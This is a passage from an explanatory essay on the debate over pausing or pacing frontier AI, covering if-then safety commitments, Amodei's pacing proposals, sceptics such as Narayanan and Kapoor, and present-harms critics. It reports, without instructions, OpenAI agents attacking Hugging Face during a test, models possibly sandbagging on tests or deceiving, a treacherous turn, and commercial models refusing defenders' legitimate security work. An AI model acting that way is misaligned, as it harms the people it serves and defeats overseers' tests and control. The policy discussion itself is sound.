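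The signatories came from well beyond AI research. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's account of the launch, lists Hinton and Bengio alongside the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute also released a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The 5% figure doesn't show that, because a person can reject unregulated development and still want the United States to build superintelligence first under some rules.

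Signatories disagreed about what the statement called for. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read it as forbidding any step with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence, and thought a reasonable version would barely affect AI development for the next few years. On that reading, the prohibition becomes stricter as companies get closer to superintelligence, but someone has to judge how close they are.

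### How a conditional promise works

People who prefer conditions want the decision to stop to depend on what a model can do. Suppose a developer worries that its next model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus. It first sets a capability threshold, such as giving a person with basic training enough help to complete work that normally takes an expert. It then has specialists test the model by trying hard to get that help from it. The tests have to be frequent enough that the model doesn't pass the threshold unnoticed between them.

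The developer also names in advance the safeguards that a model above the threshold requires. These might include filters that block dangerous answers and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. The developer commits that if the model passes the threshold before the safeguards are ready, it will hold back the release or stop training until they work.

The March 2023 letter had no such trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, which proposes that developers pause when tests reveal dangerous capabilities, notes that earlier calls for a moratorium were not linked to such tests. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The sample was small, and respondents could agree that "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities warrant a pause without agreeing on where the threshold should be.

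In 2023 defenders of these policies called them workable pauses. They argued that a company can more easily promise to stop later, under defined conditions, than stop today, and that the policy also sets the conditions for resuming. The company loses nothing if the dangerous capability never appears. Critics called the policies poor risk management. A company that writes its own thresholds can cover only the dangers it has thought of, and it also judges the test results and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Failing a test is strong evidence of danger, but a model may pass only because the testers missed something or because it recognised the test and held back.

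### What happened to the promises

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy was a prominent example. Dario Amodei told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that the company's commitments had so far "held up pretty well". In February 2026 Anthropic revised the policy and dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The policy still requires more safeguards as models reach specified thresholds, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

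The Future of Life Institute reported in December 2025 that companies' safety practices fell short of their public commitments. In its July 2026 index, it found that the commitments had weakened too. The institute isn't a neutral judge, because it campaigns for a prohibition, but anyone can check one example, Anthropic's revision. That revision supports the critics of 2023, because a promise that a company can rewrite is least reliable when keeping it becomes expensive.

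Yet companies did stop some work that summer. Sam Altman said that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, the kind meant to prepare its latest models for release. Anthropic also paused some training after incidents that summer. These pauses show that a leading company can stop part of its work without waiting for its rivals or for a law. But OpenAI stopped because its agents had already attacked another company, and an if-then commitment is supposed to stop a developer before that happens.

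Anthropic has also proposed writing conditions into law. Under its framework, as described by The Decoder, large developers would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep companies from choosing the most lenient one. Such a law would at least stop a company from quietly removing its own duty to report.

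### A request for brakes

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing all frontier AI development.

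The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter wanted the ability to brake if needed, as The Decoder put it, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. People with very different views could therefore sign. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz quotes one OpenAI signatory who was "not in favor of stopping" and another, Micah Carroll, who thought the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban.

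The statement had 1,224 signatures within a day or so. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the request. By one count, based on staff totals from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were heavily overrepresented among those who signed.

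Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, called the statement decent by the standards of 2024 and went through it clause by clause. He compared its opening, which says that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed", to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse and begin by saying that better commutes are not guaranteed. He was harshest about the words "To realize AI's potential", which he thought assumed that AI was a good thing needing only a little extra care. He preferred "address emerging risks" but found it ambiguous, since a signatory could mean preventing machines from replacing humanity and a reader could think it meant fixing models that sometimes break out of test environments. He also thought that security measures would be useless against a rapidly self-improving system. He wanted the employees to ask for an option to *stop*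 before automated research accelerated out of control.

Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better on the merits, but thought that many people would not have signed a statement with the word "stop" in it. He was probably right. The signatures therefore show wide support inside the companies for preparing to slow down, but not how many signatories would support a slowdown once the tools existed, or what evidence would persuade them. The employees also addressed their request to the government and asked nothing of their employers.

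In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged AI laboratories to work together to pace development. They thought coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

### Amodei's slower pace

Amodei (2026) went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was the Hugging Face incident, which had convinced him that a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

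He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that its employees have, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
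3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Model training would continue throughout. Amodei also rejected the pause proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He wrote that studying them to solve alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Present models are much more informative, so he thought an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

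This is a reasonable argument about when a delay is most useful, but it is unfair to the 2023 letter. Amodei writes that the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The signatories had answered that companies would use it to write common safety rules and submit to outside auditors, and his own plan begins with outside evaluators. Such arrangements take time to build, and the work can start while models are still weak. In 2016, Amodei had co-written a list of safety experiments for much weaker systems.

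His rivals responded warmly. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But according to Outlook India, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, since a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

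Trump refused a slowdown, and the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* described the plan as an attempt to hold China back. That description had some basis, because Amodei was asking China to cooperate on safety while trying to preserve an American lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

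### How much time the plan would buy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) argued that the law should require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and should limit both recursive self-improvement and the overall pace of development. One limit he suggested was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He said Anthropic would try a 14-day version on its own.

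In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these waits would delay two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |
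| Waiting period of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

These are median results from his group's model, with wide uncertainty, and they assume that companies apply the wait throughout the acceleration. He estimated that delaying a pretraining run by six weeks, while other research went on, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Even if his figures are too low by half, the proposed waiting period falls well short of the year or two that Amodei had said would greatly reduce the risk. The agency would have to lengthen it substantially, or other limits would have to provide most of the delay.

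The mathematician Olle Häggström reached a similar verdict with simpler arithmetic in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of models would pass before people lost control, and that progress stopped during each 14-day wait. The waits would then add 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After reading the second essay, he changed the slower speed to 85 km/h.

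Both men want a halt. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, longer than the American lead over China. It would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China refused and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

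Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that the benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but this if-then commitment has no threshold or test. Mowshowitz similarly complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain why he thinks safe development is possible, or how he would discover that he was wrong. Mowshowitz would also like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. The answer would show whether Amodei and the halt advocates disagree mostly about diplomacy or also about how dangerous the technology is.

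Even the first of Amodei's three steps has proved difficult. He reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic, but Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving them the same full access as an employee, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

### Stopping alone

Halt advocates also disagree about what a company should do while no agreement exists. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander criticised a position he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Its supporters hold that a company worried about catastrophe must stop regardless of what its rivals do, and that its employees should quit if it does not.

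According to Mowshowitz's reply, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a global pause but doubts that it will happen. If it doesn't, he thinks, much of the remaining hope lies in companies that take alignment seriously, and persuading them to leave the race would make a bad outcome more likely. Mowshowitz answers that people who help to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason to continue. Häggström likewise thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so. The dispute is partly about whether a careful company makes the eventual outcome safer or mainly adds to the race.

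Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a more limited pause. A company would stop training frontier models, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its rivals failed to follow. Because the company would define its own pause, it could start without first negotiating rules that suited everyone. It would risk some of its lead but would not have to leave the field permanently.

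A company could instead promise to pause only if the others did. Irving doubts that this would be easier to accept, because each company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had stopped, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence.

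## The sceptics: the argument is too weak to make law on

Those who argue over pauses and conditions agree that AI might cause a catastrophe. Other researchers have doubted this from the start, or have thought the evidence too weak to justify laws. In 2015 they mostly argued that the danger was too far away to matter. By 2026 they argued largely about how people keep control of existing systems.

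### Too far away to matter

In March 2015, two months after the Puerto Rico letter, Andrew Ng spoke at a technology conference. Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said he didn't worry about AI turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. Anyone who planned for crowding on Mars now would have to guess what the settlements will look like, and would probably solve the wrong problem. If superintelligence was that remote, safety rules written in 2015 would also have been guesswork.

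In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main professional body, sent an anonymous survey to 193 of its Fellows, researchers with long records of important work. It did so on behalf of Oren Etzioni, who wanted to find out how remote superintelligence was. The survey's one question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the shares among the 80 people who answered, and the headcounts below are calculated from those shares.

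| Answer | Share | People | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 | to 2026 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 | 2026–2041 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 | after 2041 |
| Never | 25% | 20 | – |

Etzioni considered anything more than 25 years away to be "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

One of the 54 was Stuart Russell, who did see a threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had drawn a conclusion about danger from a question about dates. Bostrom had cited a survey that did ask about danger, and more than half of the leading researchers who answered it saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad for humanity on balance,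 or catastrophic. Dafoe and Russell argued that by Etzioni's logic people should also ignore climate change. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called energy from atoms "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

*Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (World Economic Forum, 2014) argued that work on safety should start early because it would take several decades, even though its two writers expected human-level AI later than most AI scientists did.

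Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant risk can still be important, but that is a better argument for research than for law. A law based on a wrong guess about a future machine may burden companies for years without making anyone safer, whereas researchers who guess wrong can easily change direction.

The poll's first deadline passed in March 2026 without a superintelligence, so the Fellows were right to give that answer no votes. The forecast that 74 of them shared, that it would come after 2041 or never, looks much less secure. Late in 2026 Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. He was reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have used the company's chatbot to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. Nobody had verified the proof, and an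 executive's announcement does not establish that superintelligence is near, so the majority cannot yet be judged wrong. But Etzioni's horizon is now only fifteen years away, well within the range that governments plan for.

### The wrong kind of machine

Yann LeCun's doubts are more technical. He thinks that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, will not lead to human-level intelligence, however big they get. They learn mainly by predicting text, and text contains little of what a small child learns about the physical world by watching it and handling things. LeCun wants systems that learn a model of how the world behaves and use it to plan. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that works on such systems.

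Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks cope badly with cases unlike the ones they trained on. He thinks reliable reasoning also needs explicit symbols and rules, like those programmers used in earlier AI. He has kept this view as the models have improved.

If they are right, a compute threshold may cover the wrong systems, and there may be more time than the AI companies suggest. But their position has become harder to defend. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion column from late 2026, mentions that OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts claiming solutions to 377 open mathematical questions. This makes it riskier to claim that any particular intellectual task is out of reach, though it doesn't refute LeCun, since mathematics requires no understanding of how a cup falls off a table.

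Doubts about the methods also do little to settle whether to regulate. In 2023 Marcus signed the letter calling for a pause and, in May, told the US Senate that AI needed a regulator. His support for regulation is consistent with his doubts, because an unreliable system that many people trust may do great harm. A system could also break into computers or help to make a virus without understanding the world as well as a child does.

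### Places where people could step in

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), supposed for the sake of argument that superintelligence will arrive, and asked what it would need in order to exterminate humanity. When one species wipes out another, they wrote, it does so by competing for resources, by hunting and overconsumption, or by altering the environment. They looked for checkpoints on each path, meaning points at which people would see the danger growing and could intervene:

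- To do without people, an AI system would need an economy in which machines run the mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres. Each major step towards full automation is a checkpoint, and robotics advances more slowly than software.
- To kill people directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. Governments would first have to build autonomous versions of these weapons, and people could stop them.
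- To damage the climate by its own growth, it would need many more data centres and much more energy, and people decide whether to build those.
- To get people to do any of this on its behalf, it would have to manipulate them. Education and software can protect people against manipulation, as they already do against fraudulent emails.

They added that a superintelligence would have reason to preserve humanity for as long as the economy needed human labour, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

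The list is useful because it gives governments something to watch, but it can't show that anyone will act at the checkpoints. Most steps towards an automated economy are profitable, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how people could lose control by taking them. People also might not see the danger growing if a system were preparing Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 offers some evidence for both sides. OpenAI presented the incident that summer at Black Hat, a security conference. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026*, a post on a security company's blog, reports that the conference dispelled the idea that the attack had moved too fast to stop. Its writer blamed people for failing to control the agents. So there was a checkpoint, as Richards and colleagues would expect, but nobody used it in time. The attack also involved no robots, weapons or new power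 stations. Most of the checkpoints on the list are physical, and a system that acts through computer networks can do a good deal of damage before it reaches one.

Richards and colleagues also compared the case for making extinction a global priority to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of hell outweighs everything else. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero makes it more important than every other problem. They asked why people who really believed this didn't bomb data centres and outlaw AI chips. They suspected that most AI researchers would reject such measures and so didn't accept the wager.

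Yudkowsky had already given one unwelcome answer to the question by calling for everything to be shut down. The comparison with Pascal also works only if the probability of catastrophe is tiny. Someone who puts it at 5% or 10%, as Carlsmith did, isn't making Pascal's argument, because people routinely insure against much less likely losses. The disagreement is then about whether such figures mean anything.

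### Probabilities without a foundation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that probability estimates for AI catastrophe mean very little. A well-founded probability can come from a reference class, a set of similar past events. A car insurer, for example, knows how often drivers like its customer have crashed. It can also come from an exact model, as when a poker player works out the odds of a hand. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or a hundred.

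Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance, if nobody intervened, was either 0% or 100%, and further measurements settled which. A 10% estimate for nuclear war in the next decade, by contrast, reflects events that nobody can foresee, so more observation won't do much to settle it. They call a risk speculative if it is like the asteroid, in that research might show the true risk to be zero, and they put catastrophic misalignment in this class.

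Surveys don't remove the difficulty, since they collect the same kind of judgement from more people. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the organisation that helped Etzioni run his poll, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI poses such a risk. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written after the Hugging Face attack, makes the more practical objection that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe. It was written by two people who spent much of their careers studying exaggerated environmental fears. In their experience, new risks usually resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either the alarmed or their critics suppose. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with software that has no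 will of its own.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see the weakness of the numerical forecasts as a political problem. They hold that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Requiring a licence to train an AI model would do this if the only justification were a forecast that half the experts dispute.

This is a good argument against any policy that needs a precise number. A government can't use Carlsmith's 5% to decide whether a $10 billion safeguard is worthwhile if an equally careful person would say 0.05%. But not knowing a probability isn't evidence that it's low. A government that does nothing is also guessing, in its case that the risk is small enough to leave alone, and the people exposed to the risk might reasonably disagree. The asteroid comparison is also less reassuring than it looks, because astronomers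 could settle the question years before any impact, whereas AI companies keep changing the systems that researchers are trying to measure.

The sceptics' argument still supports requiring stronger justification for restrictive laws than for laws that impose little burden. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want governments to fund research on AI risks, require developers to be transparent, collect reports of accidents and protect whistleblowers. These measures would help whether the risk turned out to be large or zero.

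### AI as a normal technology

The same essay sets out a complete alternative to the picture of a machine that surpasses its makers. It uses "normal" to mean like electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades while people remained in charge. The essay presents this view as a description of AI now, a prediction about its future and advice on how to treat it. It does not cover military AI.

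They begin by arguing that invention, such as a new kind of language model, can be very fast, but its effects come only after companies turn it into products, people decide to use them and organisations change how they work. Factory owners had access to electric power for nearly 40 years before the gains in productivity became visible, because they first had to redesign their factories around it. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and correction, but took more than two decades because a car that learns from its mistakes on a public road can kill someone. On this view, a high exam score is weak evidence that an AI can do a job. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% on the American bar exam, which tests memorised law much more than the work lawyers do.

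Evidence from 2026 fits this part of the argument fairly well. The Mint columnist who mentioned OpenAI's 377 solutions also complained that his bank still had no chatbot that could sort out a transfer.

Narayanan and Kapoor next distinguish capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. They accept that AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely. In their view, a catastrophe would also require capable systems to gain a great deal of power and people to then lose control of them. They want to stop AI systems from gaining that power, whereas writers in Bostrom's tradition tend to assume that nobody can and so put their hopes in alignment. They also think AI systems should be compared with people who have AI tools, and they doubt that the systems alone would have much advantage. They predict, for instance, that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people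 at forecasting elections or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for safety because, as they admit, AI is easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard controlling AI as mostly ordinary engineering. Having a person approve every action is slow, and the person soon approves everything without looking. But a company can give a system access only to what its task requires, monitor it, make its actions reversible and halt it automatically when something goes wrong. Companies also test new systems on minor jobs before trusting them with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well only during tests, and that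 researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but they regard this as an important engineering problem that better AI will also help to solve.

They apply similar reasoning to misuse. A request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the customer is selling shoes or stealing passwords. Training a model to refuse such requests will either block honest work or fail to stop a determined criminal. They favour defences later in the attack, in spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for dangerous materials.

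### Resilience or restriction

These sceptics therefore favour a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means restricting who may build or obtain powerful models.

They developed the contrast in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed with them about the economy but thought that AI's unforeseen abilities justified extraordinary measures, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that restrictions would gain a few months at most. Nuclear nonproliferation works, to the extent it does, because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and models that anyone can download are only months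 behind the best private ones. A government that wanted its restrictions to last longer would need to control those models too, and then research, and perhaps the movement of researchers.

They offered computer security as their precedent. Programs that find software flaws faster than any human have been freely available for years, and defenders gained from them because they could inspect their own systems first. An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports their argument. American commercial models refused to examine the attacker's code, which hindered the company's staff, so they turned to a Chinese open model. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (*Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI*, 2026) that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". He had an interest in saying so, because his company's business is distributing open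 models, but the refusals did hinder its staff.

The authors concede that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, since a criminal needn't reorganise a company before using a new tool. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. They also concede that American governments have so far invested little in resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate. A policy that works only if governments become better at ordinary administration is open to some of the same doubts as an international treaty.

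### The reply, and what they have said since

*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, argues that gradual effects don't make AI a normal technology, because something may arrive gradually at first and still be unlike anything before it. But on policy it concludes, much like the work it answers, that defenders must not slow down while attackers speed up.

A more damaging reply is that danger can arise before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that risks come primarily from deployment, and that people would give systems access to important decisions only after the systems had proved reliable. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which is supposed to happen before a system is trusted. A defender of the essay can answer that better isolation and monitoring would have stopped them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging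 Face*, concluded that all companies should rethink how they secure AI agents. Hugging Face also survived the attack, as a resilient system should. Still, the attack is a reason to place duties on developers as well as on the people who use their models.

The essay's authors also say that it describes the median outcome. Laws on catastrophic risk address much worse outcomes, so a person could accept nearly all of the essay and still want such a law. The authors admit that spreading open models, which would help if AI is normal, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to prefer policies that do no harm if the essay's assumptions prove wrong. Their proposals for better defences and reporting meet that standard, but releasing the most capable models does not, because nobody can recall them afterwards.

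Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position and, on one point, moved closer to their opponents. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that they had never meant that AI's effects would be mundane or predictable. Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), quotes Narayanan calling existential threats, among other fears, "valid things to worry about", though Narayanan expects AI's large effects to take decades. In July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan told a machine-learning conference that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it.

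In September Narayanan commented on an Anthropic chart showing how much of its research work the company had handed to AI. He denied that it implied an approaching intelligence explosion. He wrote that many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people and release products only moderately faster. He expects the same in research, with people doing the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to delegate.

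But Narayanan also called this human bottleneck essential for staying in control, and thought that recursive self-improvement with no people involved could remove it. He thought regulating that process was more important and more tractable than setting compute thresholds. Such regulation would apply inside the laboratory, before deployment, where the 2025 essay had seen little need for restrictions. Amodei also wants the law to limit recursive self-improvement, but he thinks it has already begun, while Narayanan thinks the fully autonomous version is not close.

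## The critics who put present harms first

Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe is too weak to justify restrictive laws. Other critics, many of them scholars of AI ethics, think the argument also does harm. They make what philosophers call the distraction argument, which holds that talk of extinction draws public attention, money and lawmakers' time away from discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour, and leaves the companies responsible for these harms more powerful.

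### The reply to the pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023 cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots", whose authors had warned about the harms of ever larger language models. The nickname refers to their view that such a model strings words together from patterns in its training text without understanding them. The authors did not welcome the citation. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, then at Hugging Face, said "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

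Their joint reply came out on 31 March through the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru, another of the authors, had founded after leaving Google. They supported some of the letter's requests, such as ways to tell synthetic media from real media, but thought its language about "powerful digital minds" had buried these requests under hype (DAIR, 2023). They said the letter ignored the workers whom companies exploit, the data companies take without permission, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce prejudice, and the growing power of a few people. They also objected to the word "minds" because it makes a product seem responsible for what its makers do. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," they wrote.

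They wanted companies to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' outputs. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including migrants at automated borders, artists whose work companies have taken, and workers who developed post-traumatic stress from filtering a model's outputs.

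Most of these duties would fall on the company that trains a model, whatever its customers do with it, so the dispute is about more than whether to regulate uses or risks. A law could require the same developer to publish its training data and to test whether its model can help with biological weapons. The reply makes a weaker case for delaying the second duty. Its authors call the danger hypothetical and imaginary but give little argument that it is small. If it were large, other harms would be no reason to ignore it, so their priorities depend on the sceptics being right.

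### TESCREAL

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres went on to ask why so many people want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most intellectual work, in the first place. They traced the ambition to seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds.
- Extropianism, the belief that humanity should settle space and become, or create, new kinds of minds.
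- Singularitarianism, the belief that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon.
- Cosmism, which is close to extropianism.
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings.
- Effective altruism.
- Longtermism, the belief that the effects of our actions on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics.

Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while Torres was editing a series of articles on modern eugenics, according to Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted to improve the human species by controlling who had children. The biologist Julian Huxley, a leading British eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and later transhumanists hoped to improve people with technology instead. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres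 argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in this tradition, and that its racism, contempt for disabled people and other prejudices remain widespread among those who pursue AGI. The result, they say, is systems that harm marginalised groups, built by people who use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability. According to Globaia's summary of the paper, many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies.

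An argument's origins don't refute it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody rejects a correlation because of that. Whether people could switch off a superintelligence depends on the machine and the people, not on what Huxley believed. But the history is relevant when a conclusion rests on personal judgement, as Carlsmith's probabilities do. It is then reasonable to ask what else the judges tend to believe and whose suffering they tend to overlook. Gebru and Torres also make a claim about attitudes inside today's AI movement, which needs evidence about the people in it now.

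The writer Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, finds the label useful for showing outsiders what opponents in Silicon Valley have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will lead to deaths, but both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that human minds are not unique. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when an effective altruist, for example, can fear advanced AI without wanting to settle space.

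Brennan also doubts that the argument depends much on longtermism. People who fear an AI catastrophe generally expect it well before 2100, when it would kill people who are alive today or their children. Whether someone worries more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI may cause extinction within 30 years, not on what they believe about future generations. As Brennan points out, Torres supports a moratorium on AI research that might be permanent. That is closer to Yudkowsky's policy than to any AI company's.

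### Whose idea of safety

A less hostile version of the criticism appeared in *Science* in 2023. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, noted that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. Lazar and Nelson feared that governments and companies were fixing the research agenda around too narrow a set of technical problems.

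Lazar and Nelson called for a "sociotechnical" approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means studying an AI system's risks within the wider social systems it belongs to. For example, a model might pass every laboratory test and still do harm in an understaffed benefits office, where nobody has time to check its decisions. Lazar and Nelson take future dangers seriously too, arguing that only this approach can limit "current and potential dangers". They would probably accept a good deal of risk-focused law if it also considered the social systems around the model.

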